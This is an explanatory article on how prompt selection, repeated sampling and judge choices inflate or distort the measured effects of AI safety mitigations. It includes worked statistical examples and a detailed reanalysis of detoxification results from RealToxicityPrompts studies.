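# How the choice of elicitation baseline inflates the reported effects of AI safety interventions

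## What an elicitation baseline is and how it changes a measured effect

Developers add safety measures to language models, such as extra training, filters on inputs and outputs, or edits to a model's internal workings. To see whether a measure works, a tester runs the model with and without it and compares how often each version misbehaves. The rate without the measure is the elicitation baseline. This baseline depends on the prompts, the number of tries at each prompt and the standard for what counts as misbehaviour, so changing any of these can also change the reported effect.

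Suppose a developer trains a model to stop giving dangerous advice. On a set of hard prompts written to draw out such advice, the share of bad answers falls from 80% to 20%. In ordinary use, it falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. The training removed most of a large problem on the hard prompts and half of an already rare problem in ordinary use. Both can be correct measurements of the same model, and someone who sees only one will probably guess the other badly.

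### Terms

Elicitation is whatever a tester does to bring out a behaviour, including the choice of prompts, the number of tries, the sampling settings (which control how much a model's answers vary from run to run), the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and the effort put into an attack. The term is common in work on capabilities, where researchers worry that inadequate elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has written a checklist for this work called *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It lists techniques such as prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, and picking the best of several answers, and cites research that found the gain from such techniques to be comparable to that from five to twenty times more training compute. The checklist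 also includes establishing an appropriate baseline, which applies as well when testers are eliciting misbehaviour rather than skill.

A mitigation is any intervention meant to reduce a harmful behaviour. The unmitigated model is the model without the mitigation under test, though it may already have plenty of other safety training. The mitigated model is the model with that mitigation. The failure rate is the share of tested prompts or responses on which a model shows the unwanted behaviour. The elicitation baseline is the unmitigated model's failure rate under a stated elicitation. The base rate is how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, which a developer would have to estimate from production traffic (real conversations between users and a deployed model). In the invented case, the baseline on the hard prompts is 80% and the base rate is 0.4%.

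A judge also has to decide which responses count as failures. The judge can be a person, a rule such as a list of banned words, or another model. In *SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against attacks on language models, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o, and an attack succeeds only if GPT-4o gives it a score of 5. Small decisions about the judge can change the results considerably. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used a model as judge, and it refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. The refusals were concentrated among successful attacks, presumably because those responses were the most harmful. Counting each refusal as a safe response would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

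A fall in a failure rate is usually expressed as an absolute or a relative reduction. The absolute reduction is the fall in percentage points, which is 60 points on the hard prompts and 0.2 points in ordinary use. The relative reduction is the fall as a share of the starting rate, which is 75% on the hard prompts and 50% in ordinary use. Medicine has long used the same two measures, and its equivalent of the elicitation baseline is the control-group risk, the rate of bad outcomes among untreated patients. A relative reduction is hard to interpret without that rate. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, part of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) write that a relative reduction of 25% could be a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. An absolute figure needs the starting rate as well, since a change of 2 points could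 be from 58% to 60% or from 1% to 3%.

Higgins and colleagues also warn that a ratio changes when the analyst counts the opposite event, which applies directly to safety tests. A report on the invented mitigation could count safe answers instead of failures. On the hard prompts, safe answers rise from 20% to 80%, a fourfold increase. In ordinary use, they rise from 99.6% to 99.8%, a relative gain of about 0.2%. The absolute change is the same size whichever event is counted, but its sign is reversed.

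Three areas of research supply most of the cases in this subject.

Detoxification is meant to stop a model from producing insulting, hateful or otherwise offensive text. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) points out that even harmless inputs can lead to such text, so a tester can measure toxicity on harmless prompts, toxic prompts or a mixture.

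Jailbreak defence is meant to keep a model from complying with harmful requests that an attacker has reworded or disguised to get past the model's training. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they get a response that a judge rates as harmful.

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data or knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in their survey of the field, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported outcomes depend on how researchers define the target, what data they keep, and how they test whether the removed material comes back.

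### Selection by severity

Testers have a good reason to use hard prompts, because they need far fewer of them to detect an effect. By the standard sample-size formula, a team needs about 12,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.4% to 0.2% at the 5% significance level. For the fall from 80% to 20%, it needs only a dozen or so per model. If the unmitigated model never fails during the test, the team cannot calculate a relative reduction, because the starting rate is zero.

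Hard prompts make testing more efficient, but they can also make the measured absolute effect much larger. A mitigation that halves every failure rate would remove 40 percentage points on prompts with an 80% baseline, but only 0.05 points on prompts with a 0.1% baseline. The absolute reduction differs by a factor of 800 even though the mitigation is identical. Both figures are correct, but the size of a reported 40-point reduction comes mostly from the choice of prompts.

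The mix of cases in a baseline also changes the measured effect. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical treatment that cuts every patient's risk by 25%. Three quarters of the patients have a 4% risk, which falls to 3%. The remaining quarter have a 20% risk, which falls to 15%. The average risk across the trial falls from 8% to 6%, a 2-point reduction, though most patients' risk falls by 1 point and the others' by 5. If the trial had recruited equal numbers from the two groups, the same treatment would have cut the average risk from 12% to 9%, a 3-point reduction. A set of test prompts is selected much as a trial's patients are, and the proportion of hard prompts usually depends on the tester's taste.

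Kent and colleagues also consider a version in which the treatment seriously harms 2 in 1,000 patients each year. Over five years, that harm cancels the whole benefit for low-risk patients, although the trial's overall result still looks good. Mitigations also have side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests, and a small side effect matters much more when the gain is 0.2 points than when it is 60.

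A tester can measure the relative reduction on hard prompts and apply it to the base rate only if it stays roughly constant between the two settings. Sometimes it does, but the invented mitigation's relative reduction was 75% on the hard prompts and 50% in ordinary use. The hard-prompt figure can also understate the reduction in ordinary use. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* pooled 17 trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs. For the same drop in cholesterol, the relative reduction in cardiovascular events was 36% in populations where 1% of untreated people had an event each year, but 13% where 3% did. These figures imply nearly equal absolute reductions, of 0.36 and 0.39 percentage points a year.

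Neither the absolute nor the relative reduction will necessarily stay the same when the baseline changes. Applying an absolute reduction to a lower baseline can even give an impossible result. Higgins and colleagues note that a 10-point reduction in a group that starts at 7% would mean a risk of minus 3%. Subtracting 60 points from a base rate of 0.4% would also give a negative rate. The relative reduction may or may not carry over from hard prompts to ordinary use, so it has to be tested for each mitigation.

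### Selection by observed failure

Choosing severe prompts exaggerates a real effect. It is more dangerous to choose prompts because one particular model failed on them, since this can make an intervention that does nothing appear to work. Prompts are often chosen this way because a team that wants to fix a model's mistakes naturally starts by collecting them.

As an example, suppose the old model has no mitigation and the new model supposedly has one. Each prompt has its own failure probability p, the share of runs on which the old model would fail if it ran on that prompt indefinitely. Suppose p varies across prompts according to a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1. Their two parameters, α and β, set the shape, and the mean is α/(α + β), which here is 0.2/2, or 10%. The distribution is very lopsided. The old model fails in less than 1% of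 runs on nearly half of the prompts, and in more than half of runs on about 5% of them. This distribution is plausible for a safety test, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same family for the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds.

A tester runs the old model once on 1,000 of these prompts and keeps the roughly 100 on which it fails. A prompt with p = 50% is fifty times as likely to be kept as one with p = 1%, so the collection over-represents prompts the old model often fails on. Observing one failure changes a Beta(α, β) distribution to Beta(α + 1, β), so the failure probabilities of the kept prompts follow Beta(1.2, 1.8), with a mean of 1.2/3, or 40%. If the tester runs the old model on the kept prompts again, it fails on about 40 of the 100.

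The new model is no better than the old one. Its failure probabilities have the same distribution, with the same 10% average, but they are unrelated to the old model's, so a prompt that makes the old model fail is no more likely than any other to make the new one fail. On the 100 kept prompts, the new model fails about 10 times, compared with 40 for the old model, an apparent relative reduction of 75%.

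| Expected failures on a fresh run | 100 kept prompts | 900 discarded prompts | All 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| New model | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The evaluation misses the new model's other failures, which are on the discarded prompts. On those prompts, the new model fails 90 times and the old model fails 60 times.

The comparison gets worse if the tester skips the second run of the old model and uses the original run as the baseline. The old model failed on every kept prompt in that run, because the tester kept only the prompts it failed on. The baseline failure rate is then 100%, and the apparent reduction is 90%. Rerunning the old model unchanged would produce 60 points of the drop from 100% to 10%.

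Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, explain that the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a sub-sample chosen by its baseline value. A set of prompts chosen because the model failed on them, with one run each, meets both conditions. Researchers can then mistake the fall for an effect of the intervention, which Morton and Torgerson (2005) describe in their subtitle as "treatment effect without the intervention".

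Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed a benchmark that compares coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of written instructions and scripts for a task. Each pairing of an agent with a task had at most three runs per condition. They selected pairings in which the agent passed at least 80% of its runs without skills. In the runs used for selection, adding skills seemed to lower the pass rate by 16.1 points. In other runs of the same pairings, not used for selection, the loss was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a 4.0-point loss to a 3.1-point gain. The selected pairings had reached 80% partly by luck, so the runs used for selection overstated how often the agents passed without skills.

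In the worked example, rerunning the old model removes the fall from 100% to 40% but not the gap between 40% and 10%. The old model really is worse on these prompts, so the gap is not measurement noise, but the prompts represent only that model's weaknesses. More careful selection widens the gap. Suppose the tester runs the old model three times and keeps only prompts on which it fails every time. The old model's mean failure probability on the kept prompts is then 3.2/5, or 64%, instead of 40%. The new model still fails on 10%, so the spurious reduction grows from 75% to 84%.

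The spurious reduction is smaller when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Let ρ be the correlation, across prompts, between the old model's failure probabilities and the new model's, and keep the distributions of those probabilities identical. On prompts that the old model failed once, the new model's expected failure rate is then 10% + 30% × ρ, and the spurious relative reduction is 75% × (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0 this gives the 75% above. With ρ = 0.5 the new model fails on 25% of the kept prompts and the spurious reduction is 37.5%. With ρ = 0.9 it is 7.5%, and with ρ = 1, where both models have the same failure probability on every prompt, it is zero.

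Complete independence is unlikely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and slightly more often when the same company had made both. This suggests that the 75% is close to a worst case for this distribution, although the 60% is not the ρ in the formula and benchmark questions are not safety tests. A light adjustment to a model probably leaves most of its weak spots unchanged, while a comparison between models with different training is more likely to come near that worst case.

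Research on ordinary language tests found a similar effect. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the questions that a chosen model found easy from four standard test sets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Scores fell for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. Models descended from the same pretrained model as the filter usually dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose. The researchers also examined a test whose questions people had written specifically to make RoBERTa-Large fail. Most other models scored at chance level on those questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance, which is unlikely unless a test is built from the model's own mistakes.

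The bias reverses if the tester selects prompts on which the new model failed, because this kind of selection always makes the model that supplied the failures look worse. In the worked example, the new model would then fail on 40% of the kept prompts and the old model on 10%, so a mitigation with no effect would seem to have quadrupled the failure rate. This could happen if a team attacks its latest model, saves the prompts that worked, and later tries them on the previous version for comparison.

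Some of the change measured on selected prompts can be real. Zhang and Long also picked pairings in which skills had appeared to do harm. The average loss was 56.2 points on the runs used for picking and 9.9 points on the other runs (interval 2.7 to 16.8), so some of the losses were probably real. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two model families question by question. As regression to the mean predicts, scores mostly rose on questions the older version usually got wrong and mostly fell on questions it usually got right. But the newer Llama model got worse at physics and better at law, while the newer Qwen model did the reverse, and regression alone cannot explain a difference by subject.

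Researchers can estimate how much of an effect comes from the selection by repeating the whole analysis on data in which there can be no effect. Zhang and Long did this for rules that decide when an agent should load its skills. The simplest rule withheld the skills whenever the agent had done well without them. On the recorded runs, this rule and two more elaborate ones beat the policy of always loading skills by 2 to 3 points. When Zhang and Long randomly shuffled the "with skills" and "without skills" labels, which removes any real difference, the same rules gained 4.5 to 6.5 points. To explain this, they consider an agent that has a 70% chance of passing, with or without skills. It passes three runs in a row about 34% of the time. The simple rule then withholds the skills and records a score of 100%, although the expected score is 70%. Averaged over all cases, this produces a gain of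 about 10 points from luck.

### Repeated tries

The number of tries is the part of elicitation with the simplest mathematics. If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, and separate tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries go well, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 22% when p = 1% and k = 25. For the same model and prompts, a tester who tries each prompt once reports a baseline of 1%, and a tester who tries each prompt 25 times and counts it as a failure if any try fails reports about 22%. The first number is closer to what one user meets and the second is closer to what a determined attacker can get, so neither is the single true baseline.

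The table shows how this changes the measured effect. It applies the formula to both models for a mitigation that halves p from 1% to 0.5%.

| Tries per prompt | Unmitigated model | Mitigated model | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 50% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 11.8% | 10.4 points | 47% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | 24.0 points | 38% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 7.5 points | 8% |

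The relative reduction shrinks with every additional try. The absolute reduction grows at first, peaks at about 25 percentage points near 140 tries, and then shrinks as both models approach certain failure. The same mitigation can therefore look better or worse depending on the measure a report uses and the number of tries the tester makes.

The formula needs care when prompts differ, because feeding it the average p gives the wrong answer. Return to the Beta(0.2, 1.8) prompts with their 10% average. Twenty-five tries on 25 different prompts, drawn at random, produce at least one failure 93% of the time, just as the formula predicts for p = 10%. Twenty-five tries on a single prompt drawn at random produce at least one failure only 44% of the time, since on many prompts the model almost never fails however often the tester asks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language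 Models under Best-of-N Sampling* treats the two situations separately for this reason. For repeated tries on one prompt, the chance of no failure at all, averaged over prompts, is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives this average for problem-solving, where the event of interest is a correct answer, and shows that for large k it shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 0.2 that is very slow: cutting the share of prompts without a failure in half takes about 32 times as many tries.

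Differences between prompts also change how effective a mitigation appears. If a mitigation halves the failure probability of each of these prompts, the failure rate on a single try falls from 10% to 5%, a relative reduction of 50%. With 25 tries per prompt, the share of prompts that fail at least once falls from 44% to about 36%, a relative reduction of 18%. The reduction is smaller because most prompts that failed at least once in 25 tries before the mitigation still do so after it, though on fewer of those tries.

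## One toxicity filter measured with no prompt, ordinary prompts and toxic prompts

The worked examples so far used invented numbers. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google's AI lab DeepMind, provides real ones. The researchers tested several ways of making a language model less toxic, each with no prompt, with non-toxic prompts and with toxic prompts. They kept the judge and the number of tries the same, so the results show how the prompts alone change the measured effect.

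These results come from older models, which were small by current standards and could only continue a text because they had not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between kinds of prompt in newer models, which were highly likely to produce toxic text after toxic prompts but mostly did not after non-toxic ones.

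### How the test works

The prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a paper in which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a test set of the same name from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences and scored each one with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The classifier is therefore more certain that a text is toxic at a score of 0.9 than at 0.6, but the text is not necessarily worse.

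*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective API as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which nobody will be able to repeat these tests with it.

Only 2.1% of the documents in the web collection scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so a random sample of sentences would have contained few toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues instead drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1), for 100,000 in total. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt and scored it separately. After filtering, they had 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of at least 0.5, and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

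The non-toxic prompts look ordinary, but at least a third of them must be the openings of toxic sentences, because half of the original sentences scored as toxic when whole. Several models finished one non-toxic prompt, "So, I'm starting to think she's full", with a swear word. Because these prompts are not a sample of ordinary text, a baseline measured on them is probably well above the base rate for such text.

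For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Let M be the highest toxicity score among the 25. The test has two metrics:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the average of M over all prompts.
- The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which M is at least 0.5, so that at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic.

Both metrics depend only on the worst continuation of each prompt. If a mitigation cuts the number of toxic continuations of a prompt from 20 to 2, the prompt still counts as a failure. Both metrics also rise as more texts are sampled. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

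Detoxification research kept this procedure for years. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) still uses 25 continuations per prompt and both metrics. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared what developers' reports on new models cover and found that they mostly leave out toxicity.

### The output filter

Welbl and colleagues trained their 1.4-billion-parameter "unmitigated" model on C4, a collection of web text. The model still benefited from some cleaning, because C4's makers had already removed pages containing blocklisted words. With no prompt, its probability of toxicity was 16%, against 33% for GPT-2. The researchers link this difference to the training data, since 0.6% of C4 documents score as toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents.

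The output filter uses a separate toxicity classifier to score each continuation after the model has written it. If the score is below 0.01, the filter releases the text. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four times, and if no draft passes, the filter releases the one with the lowest score. The filter does not use Perspective API, the classifier that judges the results.

The table gives the results for this filter and two other mitigations. PPLM steers the model while it generates text. The strict training filter removes every document with a Perspective score above 0.05 before training, which leaves only 22% of C4.

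| Mitigation | Prompts | Probability of toxicity before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | None | 16% | 1% | 15 points | 94% |
| Output filter | Non-toxic | 44% | 5% | 39 points | 89% |
| Output filter | Toxic | 87% | 31% | 56 points | 64% |
| PPLM | None | 16% | 5% | 11 points | 69% |
| PPLM | Non-toxic | 44% | 25% | 19 points | 43% |
| PPLM | Toxic | 87% | 76% | 11 points | 13% |
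| Strict training filter | None | 16% | 4% | 12 points | 75% |
| Strict training filter | Non-toxic | 44% | 17% | 27 points | 61% |
| Strict training filter | Toxic | 87% | 41% | 46 points | 53% |

The output filter's absolute and relative reductions move in opposite directions, with toxic prompts giving the largest absolute reduction and the smallest relative one. Toxic prompts therefore inflate the filter's effect only when it is measured in percentage points. Someone advertising the filter could accurately report either a 56-point reduction with toxic prompts or a 94% reduction with no prompt.

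The filter's effect looks much steadier when measured in odds, the failure rate divided by the success rate. On toxic prompts, the odds fall 15-fold, from 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, to 0.31/0.69, or 0.45. They also fall 15-fold on non-toxic prompts. With no prompt they fall about 19-fold, but the 1% is rounded, so the true fall could be anywhere from 12-fold to 39-fold. A constant fall in odds is enough to produce the pattern in the table, because it removes nearly all of the few failures at a low baseline, but leaves many at a high baseline even after removing many. A 15-fold fall removes the most percentage points, about 59, when the baseline is near 80%, which is close to the baseline for toxic prompts.

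The filter's design also helps explain why its relative effect is weaker on toxic prompts. Suppose its classifier never made a mistake, and each draft for a given prompt had probability p of being toxic. The filter would then release toxic text only if all four drafts were toxic, which has probability p⁴. For p = 10% that is 0.01%, but for p = 90% it is still 66%. The real filter does worse when p is low, presumably because its classifier and Perspective API disagree about some texts.

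The measured effect also depends on the metric. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.35 to 0.21 with no prompt, from 0.47 to 0.25 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.72 to 0.42 on toxic prompts. Toxic prompts still give the largest absolute fall, but the relative falls are 40%, 47% and 42%, so the clear ordering in the table disappears.

### Steering with PPLM

PPLM (plug and play language model) adjusts the model's internal state as it writes each token. A small classifier, trained to recognise toxicity from that internal state, determines the direction of each adjustment, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the unadjusted model.

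Toxic prompts don't inflate either measure of PPLM's effect. The absolute reduction is 11 points, the same as with no prompt, and the relative reduction is only 13%. Non-toxic prompts give the largest absolute reduction. A tester who used only toxic prompts would conclude that PPLM barely works, although it removed more than two thirds of the failures when there was no prompt. Hard prompts can therefore make a mitigation look worse on both measures if it works poorly when the prompt strongly encourages toxic text.

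PPLM is slow, so Welbl and colleagues ran it on 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000, which still kept the sampling error on toxic prompts to about 1 point. They also repeated the whole test with continuations of up to 100 tokens that ended with a complete sentence, because cutting text off after 20 tokens can turn a harmless word into what looks like a swear word. In this second test, the output filter reduced toxicity on toxic prompts by 57 points (66%), and PPLM reduced it by 6 points (7%).

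The prompts even affect which mitigation appears better. Welbl and colleagues trained another model on documents with Perspective scores of at most 0.2, a much milder filter than the one in the table. PPLM had a lower probability of toxicity than this model with no prompt (5% against 9%), but a higher one on toxic prompts (76% against 63%). The ranking of two training filters also reversed. The stricter cut-off of 0.1 did better than 0.2 on toxic prompts (56% against 63%) but slightly worse with no prompt (11% against 9%). This reversal also appeared with the longer texts, so it is probably not due to chance in sampling, though it could be specific to those two training runs.

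### From 25 tries to a rate per response

A probability of toxicity of 16% sounds like one toxic text in six, but it is the chance of at least one in 25. With no prompt, every text starts from the same point, so each try has the same chance p of turning out toxic. The formula for repeated tries gives

1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.16, so p = 1 − 0.84^(1/25) ≈ 0.7%.

After the output filter, the same calculation gives about 0.04%. The relative reduction is still 94%, but the absolute reduction shrinks from 15 points to about 0.65 points. With no prompt, the filter therefore prevents roughly one toxic text per 150 responses. The headline reduction of 56 points is about 85 times as large, partly because of the toxic prompts and partly because of the 25 tries.

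This conversion fails for the prompted results because some prompts lead to toxic text more easily than others. It turns the 44% on non-toxic prompts into 2.3% per response, but the Beta(0.2, 1.8) prompts from the earlier example also reach 44% over 25 tries, with an average failure rate of 10% per response. The rate per response could be anywhere from 2.3%, if all prompts are equally risky, to 44%, if 44% of prompts always fail and the rest never do.

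Relative reductions have the same problem. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, the output filter's 64% reduction would correspond to an 81% reduction per response. The true figure depends on how the risk varies across prompts, which the two metrics do not measure. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes a third metric that avoids this problem, the toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that score as toxic.

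In a small replication, Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ran GPT-2 once per prompt on a part of RealToxicityPrompts that they describe as non-toxic. They found that 4.2% of the continuations scored as toxic. With 25 tries per prompt, Gehman and colleagues had found at least one toxic continuation for 48% of non-toxic prompts. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, 48% would correspond to 2.6% per response. We would expect a higher rate, such as the 4.2%, if some prompts were more likely to do so than others. This is weak evidence, however, because the replication used a different selection of prompts and a later version of Perspective API.

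Giving the two models different numbers of tries also distorts the comparison. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2 and reported that the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 17%, a relative reduction of 65%. But they gave GPT-2 25 tries per prompt and PPLM only 10, because PPLM took 14 seconds per text and GPT-2 took 0.2. With 10 tries, GPT-2's probability would have been between 23%, if all prompts were equally risky, and 48%, if each prompt either always or never produced toxic text. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 65% when both models get 10 tries.

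Welbl and colleagues used that 17% as the previous best result and reported that their strongest combination of methods, at 1%, was 17 times better. Their method had 25 tries, which made the test harder for it than for the older method. The two methods also used different base models, and because the 1% is rounded, the ratio could be from 11 to 35.

### What human raters found

Perspective API was trained to score comments people had written online, and Welbl and colleagues doubted that it was reliable on text from a detoxified model. So they recruited 49 raters and prepared 300 texts for each version of the model. At least three raters read each text with its prompt and judged the continuation very toxic, toxic or not toxic, or said they were unsure.

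A random sample from a detoxified model would have contained almost no text with a high automatic score. The researchers therefore sorted the texts into four bands by the Perspective score of the prompt and continuation together. They took 35% of the sample from each of the two lower bands and 15% from each of the two higher bands. A quarter of the texts came from toxic prompts. The researchers then weighted the ratings to undo this selection when estimating a model's overall toxicity. If the top band supplied 15% of the rated texts but only 1% of the model's actual output, each rating in that band would get a weight of one fifteenth. Without the weights, the over-sampled bands would inflate the estimate, much as hard prompts inflate a baseline.

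The raters broadly confirmed that the mitigations worked. Across the versions of the model, average human ratings fell along with average automatic scores. The raters agreed moderately with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They often disagreed about sarcasm, quotations and neutral reports of violence.

Human raters disagreed with Perspective API's scores for the texts it rated most toxic. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, the average automatic score stayed around 0.85 as mitigation got stronger, but Welbl and colleagues report that the average human rating dropped to near zero. Most of the text that the classifier still flagged was harmless, such as a review of an ale that scored 0.90. Among flagged texts from the model with the strict training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for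 the unmitigated model. The evidence is thin for the strongest mitigation, which combined all three methods, because only three of its texts scored above 0.75.

False alarms of this kind can make a mitigation look less effective than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the classifier flags all of them plus 10 harmless ones. A mitigation then cuts the toxic texts to 2, while the false alarms stay at 10. Flagged texts fall from 110 to 12, a reduction of 89%, although toxic texts fall by 98%. This matters most at low baselines, where false alarms can outnumber real failures.

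The effect of the training filters may instead be overstated, because Perspective API was used both to select the training data and to score the results. The models may have learned to avoid what the API flags, which differs slightly from what readers find toxic. The human ratings are therefore better evidence that these filters helped.

Some of the text removed was about or by marginalised groups. The training filters made the model worse at predicting text in general, but more so for text about female actors than about male ones, for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Xu, Pathak and colleagues, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, likewise found that detoxification made models less useful on African-American English and on text that mentions minority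 identities. How large the benefit looks beside these harms depends on the elicitation baseline. On toxic prompts, the strict training filter's benefit is 46 percentage points, but with no prompt it prevents about one toxic text in 190.

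## Detoxification tests that reuse old failures and old scores

Detoxification studies often test new methods on prompts that made older models produce toxic text, or compare their results with toxicity scores copied from older papers. Both practices could make a new method look better than it is. Reusing prompts distorts the results less than one might expect, as long as researchers rerun the unmitigated model. Copied scores are worse, because comparing against them can show an improvement between two identical texts.

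### The "challenging" prompts

Gehman and colleagues tested five unmitigated models on RealToxicityPrompts: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of a model called CTRL, one for web text and one for Wikipedia text. On 1,225 prompts, every model produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Only 327 of those prompts also led the modified versions of GPT-2 from the detoxification experiments to produce such a continuation. Many of the 1,225 were toxic themselves. Those that looked harmless tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

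Gehman and colleagues promised to flag the 1,225 prompts when they released the data. The documentation for the released version in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists a true-or-false field called "challenging" but doesn't describe it. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which presents a library for testing models, explains that the field marks prompts that consistently led the same five models to produce toxic text. That matches the rule used to select the 1,225, but recent papers count about 1,199 challenging prompts. The two sets are almost certainly the same selection with 26 prompts missing. The TensorFlow documentation doesn't explain the gap, but the release may differ slightly from the version in the original paper, which counts 99,016 toxic and non-toxic prompts, while the released dataset has 99,442 rows.

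"Consistently" is a little misleading here, because each model had 25 tries per prompt and needed to reach 0.9 only once. Suppose all five models have the same chance q of reaching 0.9 on any one continuation. The chance that a prompt qualifies is then

[1 − (1 − q)^25]^5.

This probability is about 69% when q = 10%, 20% when q = 5% and 0.05% when q = 1%. The rule therefore excludes nearly all prompts that rarely produce a continuation scoring at least 0.9, but it admits many prompts for which nine out of ten continuations score below 0.9. Requiring five models to fail also makes a prompt less likely to be selected by chance than requiring one model to fail once, so regression to the mean should be weaker.

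Later papers tend not to mention the selection rule. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), the main example below, call the challenging prompts "specifically designed to test model susceptibility", although they are excerpts from ordinary web pages that older models happened to continue with toxic text. Surana and colleagues describe the whole dataset as representative of real-world text, although its makers oversampled toxic sentences.

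### How recent papers use them

The mitigation in *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is GLOSS, an edit to a model's weights. The researchers feed the model 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and find directions in its internal activity that separate the two. They rank these directions by how many of the words most associated with each appear on a list of bad words. They combine the top-ranked directions and remove them from the weights. This removed 5 to 14 of the several thousand dimensions in each of the six models they edited.

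Duan and colleagues measured toxicity by averaging the scores, from 0 to 1, that the open-source classifier Detoxify gave the models' continuations. They ran every unmodified model themselves. On the challenging prompts, GLOSS lowered the average score by 38% to 54%, depending on the model.

Their second prompt set has the same limitation. The researchers picked about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection, because these were very likely to trigger toxic responses. They found that GLOSS leaves a model reasonably fluent on ordinary text, but they report no toxicity results for unselected prompts.

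*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also used the challenging prompts and Detoxify. Its method finds directions linked to toxic words and weakens them while the model generates text. The method reduced average toxicity by 38% on the language model Mistral-7B and by 34% on a fine-tuned version.

For comparison, *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) drew 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts. Its method, DeStein, calculates a correction from pairs of toxic texts and polite paraphrases, then adds it to the model's internal activations.

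| Study | Prompts | Selection rule | Model | Toxicity before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 1,199 "challenging" | Five older models all reached 0.9 | Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 44% |
| Duan and colleagues | 1,199 "challenging" | Five older models all reached 0.9 | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 43% |
| Duan and colleagues | About 1,500 from PolygloToxicityPrompts | Very likely to trigger toxic text | Qwen3-8B | 0.614 | 0.134 | 78% |
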